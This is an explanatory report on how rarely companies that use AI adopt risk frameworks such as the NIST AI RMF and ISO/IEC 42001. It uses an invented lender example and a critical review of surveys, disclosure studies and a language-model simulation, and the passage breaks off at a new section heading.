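# Why companies that use AI rarely adopt risk management frameworks, and what makes them do so

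## What the frameworks ask of a company that uses AI

An AI risk management framework is a published set of steps for finding, measuring and reducing the harm that an AI system can cause. Governments and standards bodies write these frameworks both for companies that build AI and for companies that use it in lending, hiring, medicine or office tasks. The best-known American one is the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Banks also have an older practice, model risk management, which covers credit scores and other statistical models.

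Whether companies rarely adopt these frameworks depends on what counts as adoption. A manager may know a framework by name, or a legal department may have copied its headings into a policy, but an outsider cannot tell from either fact whether anyone tests the software. To tell such cases apart, one needs to know something about what the frameworks contain.

### Developers and deployers

A developer builds an AI model or system for others to use. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work. Some deployers build or adapt the system themselves, but most buy it.

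The deployer of an AI system decides whether to buy it, which task it will do, who may use it, how closely a person must check its output, and when to stop using it. NIST's *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks* lists piloting, compatibility with older systems, legal compliance and the management of organizational change as deployment work, and assigns purchasing to staff with financial, legal or policy authority. The developer controls the training data and design of a bought model. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* warns that a developer may not be open about its risk measurements, and that those measurements may not fit the deployer's purpose.

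Developers also often have no information about how customers will use a system, and a deployer may not notice that its own use carries risks the developer never considered. For example, a software company may know that its product summarizes documents well on average, but a lender needs to know whether it invents an income figure for a self-employed applicant, and probably nobody will test for that unless the lender does.

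### The NIST framework

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the working part of the framework into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. These are subdivided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes in a sentence or two something that should be true of the organization, such as having a way to inventory its AI systems and the resources to do so.

Govern applies to the whole organization. It includes written policies, named roles, staff training, executive responsibility for decisions about risk, the inventory, and a procedure for retiring systems safely. One of its six categories covers software and data from other companies, and includes a contingency plan for the failure of a high-risk vendor system.

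Map concerns one system in one setting. Staff write down what the system is for, who will use it, which laws apply, what it cannot do, how people will oversee it, and whom it could harm and how badly. The company should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead.

Under Measure, the company tests the system before deployment and regularly afterwards, in conditions close to actual use. The tests cover reliability, safety, security, privacy and bias, among other things. NIST wants people other than the system's front-line developers, or independent assessors, to take part. The company records any risks it cannot measure.

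Under Manage, the company acts on the results. It decides whether deployment should proceed, ranks the risks, and chooses whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. It monitors what vendors supply and tells affected people about incidents. The strongest provision is subcategory Manage 2.4, under which the company assigns responsibility for overriding or deactivating a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use.

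NIST prescribes no risk tolerance, so each company decides how much risk is acceptable. A lender that accepts an error in one draft out of five and a lender that accepts one in a thousand can both be using the framework. A company can also use only part of the framework, since NIST lets users choose among the categories and says the actions are neither a checklist nor necessarily an ordered series. A companion Playbook suggests concrete actions, and companies may use as many or as few of them as they like.

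By a simple count, 37 of the framework's 72 subcategories call for documentation. These include 15 of the 18 in Map but only 4 of the 13 in Manage, which covers decisions to proceed, respond or switch a system off. NIST expects most users to put Govern in place and then start on Map. A company that works in that order and loses interest halfway will have many documents and few working controls. The documents come first and cost less than the controls, but they are useful, because nobody can tell that a system has strayed from its intended use unless somebody recorded that use.

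NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, according to a notice now on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). These edits would affect Govern 3, the category on workforce diversity. The subcategories on inventories, vendors and switching systems off don't mention these subjects.

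### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. It sets requirements for how an organization runs its processes, not for how its product performs. A company could conform to it while using a mediocre AI system, provided it had assessed the risks, decided what to do about them and kept checking.

ISO's *Information technology* (2023) sets out requirements that form a cycle of planning, operating, reviewing and correcting. The company first identifies its role towards the AI systems (provider, developer, user and so on) and sets the boundaries of the management system. Top management issues an AI policy. The company then sets criteria for acceptable risk, designs a risk assessment that gives comparable results when repeated, and separately assesses how the AI systems, including their foreseeable misuse,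 could affect individuals, groups and society. It runs and monitors these processes, audits itself, reports the findings to management and corrects any problems.

ISO defines a control as any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a review step or a limit on access. Annex A of the standard lists controls for reference. Ami Mohandas, writing for the association Women in CyberSecurity, counts 38 of them under nine objectives, which range from data management and impact assessment to dealings with suppliers. A company does not have to adopt them all. It decides which controls its risks require, checks the annex for any it has missed, and writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies what the company included and left out. Management approves the resulting plan and accepts the remaining risk. In *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*,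 a summary for privacy professionals, Davies calls the standard "light on detail" and thinks it will suit companies already developing their own frameworks better than those that want a ready-made one.

The company also decides which part of itself the standard covers. "Organization" in the standard then refers only to that part, and "top management" to the people who run it. A bank could therefore apply the standard to its fraud-detection unit but not its loan desk.

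ISO/IEC 42001 differs most from the NIST framework in allowing certification, a written statement by an outside auditor that an organization meets the standard within a stated scope. According to DataGuard's *ISO 42001*, a compliance vendor's guide, the auditor first reviews documents and then assesses how the management system works in practice. ISO (2025) published its requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems in July 2025, nineteen months after the standard. Until then, certifiers had the general international rules for auditing management systems, which contain nothing specific to AI.

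### Model risk management

Model risk management, a practice developed in banks, means keeping an inventory of the models that feed into decisions, testing them independently and monitoring them. Three US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on it in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes an inventory with enough information to understand each model's risks, and validation that normally comes before first use. Validators examine the model's design and compare its output with actual outcomes. The guidance also calls for critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed, and for monitoring while the model is in use. The same principles apply to a vendor's model, even if the vendor does not share its code and data. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than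 $30 billion in assets. They will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act on unsafe practices or violations of law that stem from poor management of model risk. The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announces plans for a request for information on how banks use both.

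### One lender, three frameworks

In an invented example, a regional lender with $12 billion in assets buys an AI assistant from a software company. The assistant reads each application file, which includes a credit score from a separate statistical model, and drafts the memo explaining why the lender approved or refused the loan. A human underwriter makes the decision and signs the memo. The likely failures are easy to miss. A draft may state an income that appears nowhere in the file, or give a reason for refusal that was not the underwriter's. After a few hundred good drafts, the underwriters may stop reading closely.

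Under the NIST framework, the chief risk officer enters the assistant in the inventory and names an owner, such as the head of underwriting. The owner describes the intended use, the known limits and the people a bad memo could hurt, and the lender decides whether to continue. An analyst who had no part in buying the assistant then runs it on 200 closed files, counts the drafts that misstate a fact, and checks whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups of applicants. NIST sets no limit on errors, so the lender sets its own, perhaps delaying the launch if the assistant invents even one income figure. After launch, the analyst samples drafts every month, and the owner can turn the assistant off. The lender ends up with an inventory entry, a description of use, a test report, a list of risks with the response to each, and an incident log, all kept in its own files.

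A lender that finds this too general can use a version for its own industry. The US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework in February 2026. *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, describes it as non-binding but likely to become a reference point in examinations and contract negotiations. *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, says the framework sorts its 230 control objectives by stage of AI adoption, so that a company new to AI has fewer to meet.

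Much of the work is the same under ISO/IEC 42001, but more people have to approve it. Executives first decide whether underwriting falls within the scope. If it does, they issue the AI policy, the compliance department assesses the risks to the lender and the consequences for borrowers, and a designated manager approves the risk treatment plan. In its statement of applicability, the lender includes the controls on suppliers and responsible use and explains why it omits others, such as some of those on developing AI systems. It also keeps a scope statement, training records, and logs of incidents and of departures from the standard. Internal auditors check the work, and then an outside auditor does. If the lender passes the outside audit, it receives a certificate.

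The two frameworks do not match point for point. A NIST table pairs the subcategories of NIST's framework with entries in the final draft of the ISO standard. It matches the power to deactivate a system with ISO entries on intended use, information for users, technical documentation and responsible design, none of which is plainly about switching a system off. ISO lets a company add its own controls, and this lender would be wise to add one for deactivating a system.

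The credit score is a model in the regulators' sense, so the lender's model risk staff would list it, validate it and compare predicted defaults with real ones. The assistant falls outside the model risk management guidance because it is generative, although it writes the explanation that the lender keeps on file. The lender is also well under the $30 billion threshold, so the guidance is mainly relevant to it if its models are unusually numerous or complex. For tools outside the guidance, the regulators point banks to the banks' own risk management and governance practices. The lender could therefore leave the assistant out of its model inventory without departing from the guidance. A careful lender would still have its validators treat the assistant like any other model, checking drafts against files before launch and sampling them afterwards, and would keep a validation report and regular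 monitoring reports.

### Five levels of adoption

The lender could truthfully claim to have "adopted" a framework at any of five levels.

Level 1: the company knows the framework. The compliance manager has read the NIST document.

Level 2: the company says that the framework influences its decisions. An executive ticks that box in a survey.

Level 3: the company has a written policy. The policy requires underwriters to check every draft against the file.

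At level 4, the company runs the controls. The analyst samples drafts each month, and the head of underwriting suspended the assistant in March when errors passed the limit.

Level 5: an outsider checks the controls. An auditor or supervisor has looked at the samples and at the record of the suspension.

Implementation begins at level 4, when controls are running and can change or stop a deployment. If the analyst writes a monthly report but nobody has the authority to act on it, the lender is still at level 3.

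Symbolic adoption, which researchers also call decoupling, is having the policy or the certificate without the daily practice it describes. It need not involve dishonesty. One lawyer can write the lender's policy in a week, but checking drafts takes some of every underwriter's time for as long as the assistant is in use, and the underwriters have loans to close. Customers and survey firms can ask to see a policy much more easily than they can watch underwriters check drafts. The frameworks also let the company set its own scope and limits, and a company under pressure can set them where they will cause little trouble. NIST concedes that using its framework will not by itself provide the accountability or incentives that risk management needs. ISO acknowledges, in a note to its definition of a control, that controls may not always have the intended effect.

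An outside audit narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The audit's second stage is meant to catch policies that nobody follows, but the auditor examines only what is in scope. A certificate for the fraud-detection unit therefore puts that unit at level 5 but gives a borrower no information about the loan desk. Companies also don't always reach the levels in order. At a small lender with no written policy, the chief credit officer may read every draft and withdraw the software after two bad ones. That lender has a working control, but a survey that asks about policies would record it as having no controls.

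## How many companies have adopted a framework, and why the surveys disagree

Most of the evidence on adoption comes from surveys, and most surveys cover influence and policies (levels 2 and 3). In the main international survey, about a third of organizations say ISO/IEC 42001 influences their AI decisions, and about a third say the same of the NIST framework. Well over half report having some kind of AI policy, but far fewer report controls in full operation. The surveys also provide little information about small firms, which make up most of the companies that use AI.

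### The main surveys

The consulting firm McKinsey asked about frameworks most directly, in a survey it ran with Stanford University's AI Index, reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled people in those jobs. AICPA and CIMA's *Global Survey Reveals Growing AI Adoption Gap* (2026) summarizes a survey of executives that the accountancy association ran with North Carolina State University. Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024) scored companies on individual controls in an older survey by Stanford and the consulting firm Accenture, reported in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*.

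| Survey | Date | Who answered | Figure closest to adoption | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, with McKinsey | December 2025 to January 2026 | About 500 organizations, none in China; people with responsibility for or expertise in AI governance, risk or investment | 36% cite ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence, 33% the NIST framework | 2 |
| The same survey | The same | The same | 11% have no responsible AI policy | 3 |
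| ISACA | Published 2026 | More than 3,400 professionals in IT audit, governance, security and privacy | 38% have a formal, comprehensive AI policy; 25% have no active policy | 3 |
| Reuel and colleagues | February to March 2024 | 1,000 top executives at companies with revenue of about $500 million or more | 0.8% had at least seven-eighths of the relevant controls in full operation | 4 |
| AICPA and CIMA | Fall 2025 | 1,735 executives in eight regions | 24–27% have adequate AI skills, IT systems or regulatory preparation | None; this is readiness |

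### Influence and policies

McKinsey asked respondents which laws, standards and principles influenced their decisions about responsible AI. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, came first with 60%, followed by the EU AI Act with 43%, then ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework. Respondents could choose several answers, so between 36% and 69% cited ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework, depending on how many chose both. McKinsey had not offered either as an answer before, so there are no earlier figures to compare.

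An organization can be influenced by the NIST framework without implementing it. The regional lender in the invented example could tick the same box as a bank that tests every system before launch, even if it had only copied NIST's headings into a policy. The 33% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of these organizations that implement the framework, and the real share is probably much lower.

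The surveys disagree more about policies. Stanford HAI reports that the share of organizations with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a year, while ISACA found that 25% had no active AI policy in 2026. Part of the gap must come from who answered. People who work in AI governance are at organizations that have already created that job, whereas IT auditors and privacy officers could work almost anywhere. The questions also differed. The 11% comes from a question about the effect of responsible AI policies, which offered "have not implemented" as one answer, and the percentages exclude people who chose no answer. ISACA asked more directly and separated the 38% with a formal, comprehensive policy from another 30% with a limited one.

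Part of the fall from 24% to 11% could also be due to a change in who answered. According to McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, the previous wave covered more than 750 leaders in 38 countries, in jobs ranging from engineering to finance. The new wave was a third smaller, and McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) describes its respondents as people with direct responsibility for or expertise in AI governance, risk or investment. Still, ISACA's figure for formal policies rose from 28% to 38% over about the same period, so written policies are probably spreading, though more slowly than the McKinsey numbers suggest.

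McKinsey also gives each organization a maturity score. A score of 1 means the organization has developed basic responsible AI practices, 2 means it is integrating them, 3 means all the necessary practices are in place, and 4 means a comprehensive program is fully operational. The average was 2.3, up from 2.0. A score of 2.3 falls somewhere between having a policy and running the controls on the five levels of adoption. The two averages aren't quite comparable, because McKinsey added a dimension in this wave for AI agents that act with some independence. Only about a third of organizations scored 3 or more on strategy, on governance or on control of agents.

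### Controls

Evidence on level 4 is thinner, and respondents mostly decide for themselves what counts as a control. McKinsey asked which risks an organization considered relevant and which it was actively mitigating. The two shares were almost equal for inaccuracy (74% and 71%) but further apart for cybersecurity (72% and 61%), privacy (54% and 44%) and unintended actions by autonomous systems (44% and 29%). "Actively mitigating" inaccuracy could describe the analyst who checks 200 drafts against closed files or an email reminding underwriters to read carefully.

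Two of ISACA's questions relate more closely to the NIST framework's provision on switching a system off. Of its respondents, 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% did not know whether their organization had a documented process for shutting down or overriding one. Their organizations may still have a process that someone in another department knows about. But the respondents are auditors, security specialists and risk staff, who would have to test or use such a process, and it is unlikely to work well in an emergency if they have never heard of it.

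Reuel and colleagues made the most careful attempt to measure controls. They asked executives which AI risks were relevant to their companies, then listed specific measures for those risks, such as reducing bias or red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses). Each measure scored 100 if it was fully in operation and 0 otherwise. The average score was about 35, so the average company had about a third of the relevant measures in full operation. Seven percent had none in full operation.

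In this survey, 9% of companies reached the top band for organizational measures, such as governance structures and processes for assessing risk, but only 0.8% reached it for technical and operational measures. Reuel and colleagues read this as a gap between planning and execution. Some of the gap comes from their scoring, which gave partial credit for a half-built governance process but none for a half-built control, so the top band was harder to reach on the operational side. The scoring also favored companies that had looked less hard for risks, because it counted only the measures against the risks each company named. Companies that named more risks did score lower.

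Even so, the low average deserves some weight, because most of the likely biases would make the sample look better than companies in general. The survey left out smaller companies and targeted those that had identified AI risks or expected regulation. Top executives answered for their own companies, and Reuel and colleagues list social desirability and self-selection among the weaknesses of their method. The data are from early 2024, though, and many companies have written policies and bought monitoring tools since.

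The survey by AICPA and CIMA has no figure for framework adoption, but it does cover whether companies have the means to run controls. Only about a quarter of executives said their organizations had enough people with AI skills, and about as many said their IT systems and regulatory preparation were sufficient. Among smaller organizations, fewer than one in five had the people or the systems. Even among the 453 organizations that said AI was already changing their business model, only about half felt ready. A company without skilled staff will struggle to test a system against real cases, even if its policy requires such tests.

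All of these surveys come from organizations with something to sell. McKinsey and Accenture advise companies on AI, ISACA offers three new credentials in AI audit, security and risk, and AICPA and CIMA train accountants to use AI. Their commercial interests can favor different results, since a large gap helps sell training, while a rising trend helps persuade hesitant customers that everyone else is already buying. These interests probably affect which questions get asked and which results reach the headline more than they affect the answers.

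For level 5, the best available evidence is the number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which comes up in the section on that standard.

### What companies put in public documents

Some researchers study what companies publish instead of what they tell pollsters. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, examined the public information of 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. Only 13% said they aligned their AI strategy with a formal governance framework, and 53% of those named the EU AI Act, which is a law. The share that publicly aligns with the NIST framework is therefore at most 13% and probably much lower. About 40% of the companies reported that the board or a committee oversees AI, but only 12.4% reported a policy to ensure human oversight of AI systems.

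These numbers are far below McKinsey's, partly because the sample is broader and partly because a company can follow a framework without announcing it. According to the report's key statistics, 72% of companies "do not report conducting any impact assessment" of AI. *The human cost of the AI governance gap*, Fowler's summary for Thomson Reuters, instead states that 72% conduct none. Fowler works for the foundation that collected the data, as its director of responsible business.

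*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined the simpler question of whether large companies publicly acknowledge that AI carries risks. It covered the 100 largest listed companies in the world by market value and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The team collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model sorted the relevant passages into 24 types of AI risk, and people checked every classification. A statement counted as an acknowledgement if it recognized that a risk existed or was relevant, even if the company described no response.

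Of the top 100 companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. For the top 1,000, the estimate is 62%, plus or minus eight points. That implies a rate of about 65% among companies ranked 101 to 1,000, twice the rate in the top 100. If the pattern continues further down, the rate would be even higher among smaller companies.

Saeri and colleagues point out the main limits of this as a measure of adoption. A company may manage a risk but keep quiet about it to protect a competitive advantage. Another may mention a risk because its lawyers advised it to, and then do nothing. The team emailed 173 of the companies to invite corrections and missing documents, and only 16 replied. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed the design but, according to the paper, did not influence the results. Acknowledging a risk does not reach even level 1, since a company can recognize a risk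 without having heard of any framework. The study is more useful for comparing groups of companies than for estimating how many manage their risks.

UK law requires companies to describe their principal risks in their annual reports, which makes it possible to separate general warnings about AI from specific ones. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify AI passages in 9,821 reports from 1,362 listed companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained a passage graded as substantive. To get that grade, a passage had to explain how the harm would come about and name a concrete control, system or target. One of their examples is a company that sets aside £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU AI Act by a certain date. They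 graded a sentence saying that AI is evolving rapidly and may affect the business as boilerplate, because it could appear in any report.

The finding that 41.2% of reports mention AI risk is more reliable than the finding that 4.3% discuss it substantively. When Jaworski and Sutton compared the classifier with 474 passages labeled by a person, it found 97% of the passages about risk, and 82% of those it marked as risk were correct. It matched the human labels less well on finer distinctions. Each report also received the most common grade among its passages, so a report with one detailed passage and four vague ones counted as vague. More than 4.3% of reports must therefore contain at least one substantive passage, though it is not clear how many more. About one in ten of the reports that mention AI risk was graded substantive, which fits the survey evidence that talk about AI risk spreads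 faster than controls.

American companies appear more forthcoming. Vien (2025), in *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI*, reported that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a material risk in their annual filings in 2025. Cybersecurity Dive traces the finding to The Conference Board, a business research group, and gives the 2023 figure as 12%. But these filings warn investors about dangers to the company, which can include falling behind rivals in AI. A warning like that may have nothing to do with the harms that the frameworks address, such as wrong income figures or unfair refusals.

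### The Fortune 500 claim

Many people repeat the claim that 40–60% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have adopted the NIST framework, but it appears to have no source. Those who cite it don't name a survey, sample or date, or define "adopted".

One real figure in that range is 56%, the share of Fortune 500 companies that had cited AI as a risk. Ma (2024), in *The number of Fortune 500 companies flagging AI risks has soared 473.5%*, reported that the research firm Arize AI had counted 281 of them. Somebody may have reported this as the number of companies that follow NIST, but there is no documented link, and the resemblance could be a coincidence.

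The claim goes far beyond any evidence in these studies if it is about implementation, though it would not be absurd as a guess about influence. McKinsey's 33% covers organizations around the world, many of which have no particular reason to follow an American agency, and the share among the largest US companies could well be higher.

### Counting firms and counting workers

Whether adoption is rare also depends on how one counts companies. For example, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares two estimates of AI use in the United States at the end of 2025. The Census Bureau's survey, which counts each firm once, found that about 18% of firms used AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of executives, which weights firms by employment, found that 78% of workers were at firms that used AI.

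According to Allen's breakdown, 950 of every 1,000 American firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the nine with 250 or more employ 56% of the workers. Larger firms are also more likely to use AI. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in spring 2026, compared with 32% of those with 100 to 249 and just under 20% of all firms.

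By a rough calculation, weighting the Census figures by employment explains only part of the gap. If about 20% of firms with fewer than 100 employees use AI, weighting raises the total from about 20% to about 31%. Even if every firm with 250 or more employees used AI, the total would reach only 66%, still short of 78%. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the questions and in who answered them. Allen suggests that people may take the Census question to mean substantial use, because earlier versions of it did, and that senior executives may now feel pressure to say their firms use AI.

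Small changes in wording can change these figures a lot. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions", and the reported rate in manufacturing more than doubled. The San Francisco Fed's *Early Findings on Small Business Use of AI* (2026) reports that nearly 40% of small businesses in a 2024 survey, including sole proprietors, were either using AI or planning to.

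The same arithmetic applies to frameworks. Of the 1,000 firms, about 200 use AI, and only three or so of those have 250 or more employees. Suppose that a third of these large users followed a framework and that no smaller firm did. About half a percent of AI-using firms would then be following one, but they would employ about 23% of the people who work at AI-using firms. Both figures would be correct, but the first would matter more to a standards body trying to reach the typical firm. The second is better for estimating how many employees work under a framework, although a large firm may apply it in only one department.

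The general surveys mostly cover large firms. Reuel and colleagues excluded companies with less than $499 million in revenue, and McKinsey's questions are for people in charge of AI governance, whom a firm with twelve employees is unlikely to have. A statement that "a third of companies" cite the NIST framework therefore describes only a tiny part of the firms using AI. Saeri and colleagues also cite Census figures showing that AI use among firms with 250 or more employees rose to 42% by August 2026, so the number of large companies that need controls is still rising while researchers try to count those that have them.

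### Stated obstacles and named owners

When McKinsey asked about the main obstacles to responsible AI measures, 59% of respondents cited gaps in knowledge and training, 48% cited limited budgets or other resources, 41% cited regulatory uncertainty, and 38% cited technical limitations. Only 14% cited a lack of support from executives.

These answers show what people working on AI governance find difficult, but they are weaker evidence about why other companies don't do that work. Apart from "other", the published list of answers has no option for a company that has little reason to adopt a framework because no customer, regulator or court asks about its controls. A manager responsible for AI governance would be unlikely to give that reason anyway. Companies that never considered a framework are probably scarce in the sample, but their reasons matter most for explaining low adoption.

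The share citing knowledge gaps rose from 51% to 59% between the two waves, even as policies became more common and maturity scores went up. If lack of knowledge were the main barrier, we would expect fewer companies to cite it as more of them acted. Companies may discover how much they don't know only when they begin, which would make the complaint partly a result of adoption. The change in the sample could also account for some of the rise.

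The finding about ownership is more promising for anyone looking for a way to change company practice, but it has similar problems. McKinsey reports an average maturity score of 2.6 for organizations with clear ownership of responsible AI, particularly those that gave it to a dedicated AI governance role or to internal audit and ethics staff. Organizations with no clearly accountable function averaged 1.8, a big difference on a four-point scale.

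The 2.6 cannot be the average for every organization with a named owner. According to Stanford HAI, only 5% of organizations had no function with primary responsibility, so if the other 95% had averaged 2.6, the overall average would be close to 2.6 rather than 2.3. The 2.6 seems to be the average for the roughly 22% that gave primary responsibility to an AI governance role or to internal audit and ethics. The other organizations with an owner, which mostly chose security, risk or data teams, must then have averaged about 2.2. The low score comes from only about 25 organizations, 5% of the 500.

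The comparison also doesn't show that appointing an owner improves anything. Governance is one of the five dimensions in McKinsey's score, so an organization with a clear owner may get some of its points for having one. Size could matter too. Among organizations with revenue of at least $30 billion, 41% expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI, while most of those with revenue under $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million. A company with a large budget can afford both a head of AI governance and a testing team. Companies that appoint an owner may also have been different beforehand. A board that worries about AI is likely to appoint an owner and pay for controls, and it might have paid for the controls even without appointing an owner.

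A better study would follow companies before and after they appointed an owner and compare them with similar companies that did not. It would also ask whether the owner can stop a deployment, since appointing one without that authority would probably raise a company's maturity score and leave it at level 3.

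## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework: voluntary guidance that nobody checks

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 required NIST to write an AI risk framework. NIST asked the public for information, held three workshops, and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts before it released version 1.0 in January 2023. It wrote the framework for organizations of every size and in every industry. No company has to tell NIST that it follows the framework, and NIST does not inspect the companies that say they do.

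### Additions and a pending revision

Since 2023 NIST has mostly supplemented the framework rather than revising version 1.0. The most useful addition for deployers is probably the generative AI profile of July 2024. A profile adapts the framework to one technology or setting. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Says Risk Management is Central to Generative AI Adoption*, Chloe Autio, who runs Autio Strategies, describes this one as a list of 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, with suggested actions for each. The regional lender in the invented example could use it for its drafting assistant, which the bank regulators' guidance on models does not cover.

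In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, and in July it published draft templates for public documentation about AI. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on how organizations handle AI failures and attacks. The report lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a White House order of September 29, 2026 tells agencies to write instead of "artificial intelligence". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the new term covers the same systems for now and that agencies don't have to rewrite existing documents. By September 30 NIST had renamed its AI topic page *Super intelligence*, but the AI Risk Management Framework kept its name.

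The revision that the White House ordered in July 2025 has moved more slowly. NIST's page on the framework lists no draft of it.

The page also has no figures on how many organizations use the framework. NIST promises to review the framework's usefulness regularly and links to examples from organizations that use it. These examples can show that an organization managed to apply the framework, but not how often this happens, because a company that tried it and gave up has little reason to submit its story. The best estimate of the framework's reach therefore still comes from McKinsey's survey, in which 33% of organizations named it as an influence.

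### A simulated lender

Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, start from the claim that companies can know the framework without adopting it. They cite "From Framework to Practice" (2025), an article by F. H. Kolo on mid-sized enterprises in the little-known *Asian Journal of Research in Computer Science*. This is weak support, because they don't describe Kolo's sample or method, and the article's title mentions only "RMF", which is also the abbreviation for an older federal computer security framework. Fabius and Graubart, in *Beyond Compliance*, discuss the trouble US agencies have had applying that older framework. If that is the framework Kolo studied, the article provides no evidence about AI.

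Simons and Broniatowski's simulation is more informative. They gave the text of NIST's framework to a language model, GPT-5.5, and told it to answer as one of four people at a consumer lender: an enterprise executive, a business-line executive, a middle manager, or a system owner, who works closest to the AI. In half of the prompts, the lender used a statistical model that scores loan risk, and in the other half it used an AI assistant for underwriters, much like the one in the invented example.

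Each prompt also contained one of three problems. In one, the lender had made a borderline decision against an applicant and justified it weakly. In another, its lending appeared to differ for a legally protected group. In the last, underwriters had stopped using the system as intended and relied on it too much. Simons and Broniatowski ran every combination five times, producing 120 answers.

A language model separately scored the answers against fixed criteria. All 120 got full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into tasks that a person in that role could do, and working out who was responsible for what. The answers differed on what Simons and Broniatowski call governance value. To earn it, an answer had to explain how policies, reviews and dashboards would help the organization notice problems, make decisions or correct mistakes, rather than just list them. In particular,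 the information had to reach someone with the power to change something, and the decision had to get back to the staff who would carry it out.

| Role that the model played | Turned the framework into tasks | Strong connection to authority | Governance value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise executive | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Line executive | 30 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Middle manager | 30 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
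| System owner | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

Simons and Broniatowski's explanation is that companies concentrate authority at the top, while the people who first see trouble usually work further down. They do not conclude that executives reason better. At the invented lender, the analyst who samples drafts would see the errors first, but only the head of underwriting can suspend the assistant, so the lender did well to make the head of underwriting the system's owner.

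Governance value appeared about as often in answers about the scoring model (27 of 60) as in answers about the assistant (30 of 60). The gap was much larger for risk reduction, a stricter test that required a concrete mechanism for making harm less likely or less severe. Seventeen answers about the scoring model passed, but only five about the assistant did.

Simons and Broniatowski attribute this to how well the framework fits each system. A scoring model has thresholds, validation results and a record of how often staff override it, so a manager who finds a problem has something to adjust. An assistant can affect which facts an underwriter notices and how the underwriter explains a decision, and neither effect has a threshold to adjust. The scorer judged the framework a full fit for the scoring model in all 60 answers, but for the assistant in only 33. No answer with a poorer fit passed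 the test of risk reduction.

Overreliance on the assistant was the hardest problem. Of the 20 answers about it, 16 had full fit and seven had governance value, but none reduced risk. The apparent disparity in lending went best, with governance value in 28 of 40 answers across both systems, probably because people at every level of a lender recognize it as a legal danger.

### What the simulation cannot show

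Executives scored higher than system owners partly because of how answers were graded. An answer had to connect the work to someone with authority, and the model playing the enterprise executive already had that authority, so its higher scores are unsurprising. The size of the gap is still of some interest, because a system owner could also write an answer that gets a warning to the right person. The model rarely did so in that role, even though it knew who that person was.

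The study also reports very small p-values, but they measure how consistently GPT-5.5 answers these prompts, since the five answers to each prompt came from one model and not from five companies. Only one kind of scorer judged the answers. Simons and Broniatowski call their scoring diagnostic rather than a validated measure, and they list tests with human teams and several raters as next steps.

Simons and Broniatowski are too confident that misunderstanding is not the main obstacle to adoption. They base this claim on the fact that every simulated employee could use the framework. But a language model that has just received the framework, and has no loans to close, is a poor stand-in for a manager who has never opened it. They admit that their simulated staff knew the organization unusually well, and respondents in McKinsey's survey cited gaps in knowledge more often than any other obstacle.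 The simulation shows at most that knowing how to use the framework would not be enough to make companies adopt it.

It also doesn't show whether NIST's framework is better or worse than another framework, or than none, because every prompt included NIST's. A lender with no framework would have the same trouble getting a warning from an analyst to an executive.

The practical advice is still reasonable. Simons and Broniatowski want NIST to state, for each activity, which decision it should improve and who needs the authority to act on it, and to give separate advice for systems embedded in people's daily work. NIST helped pay for this research, which criticizes its own guidance, through an institute that it and the National Science Foundation fund.

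### Federal agencies had a duty

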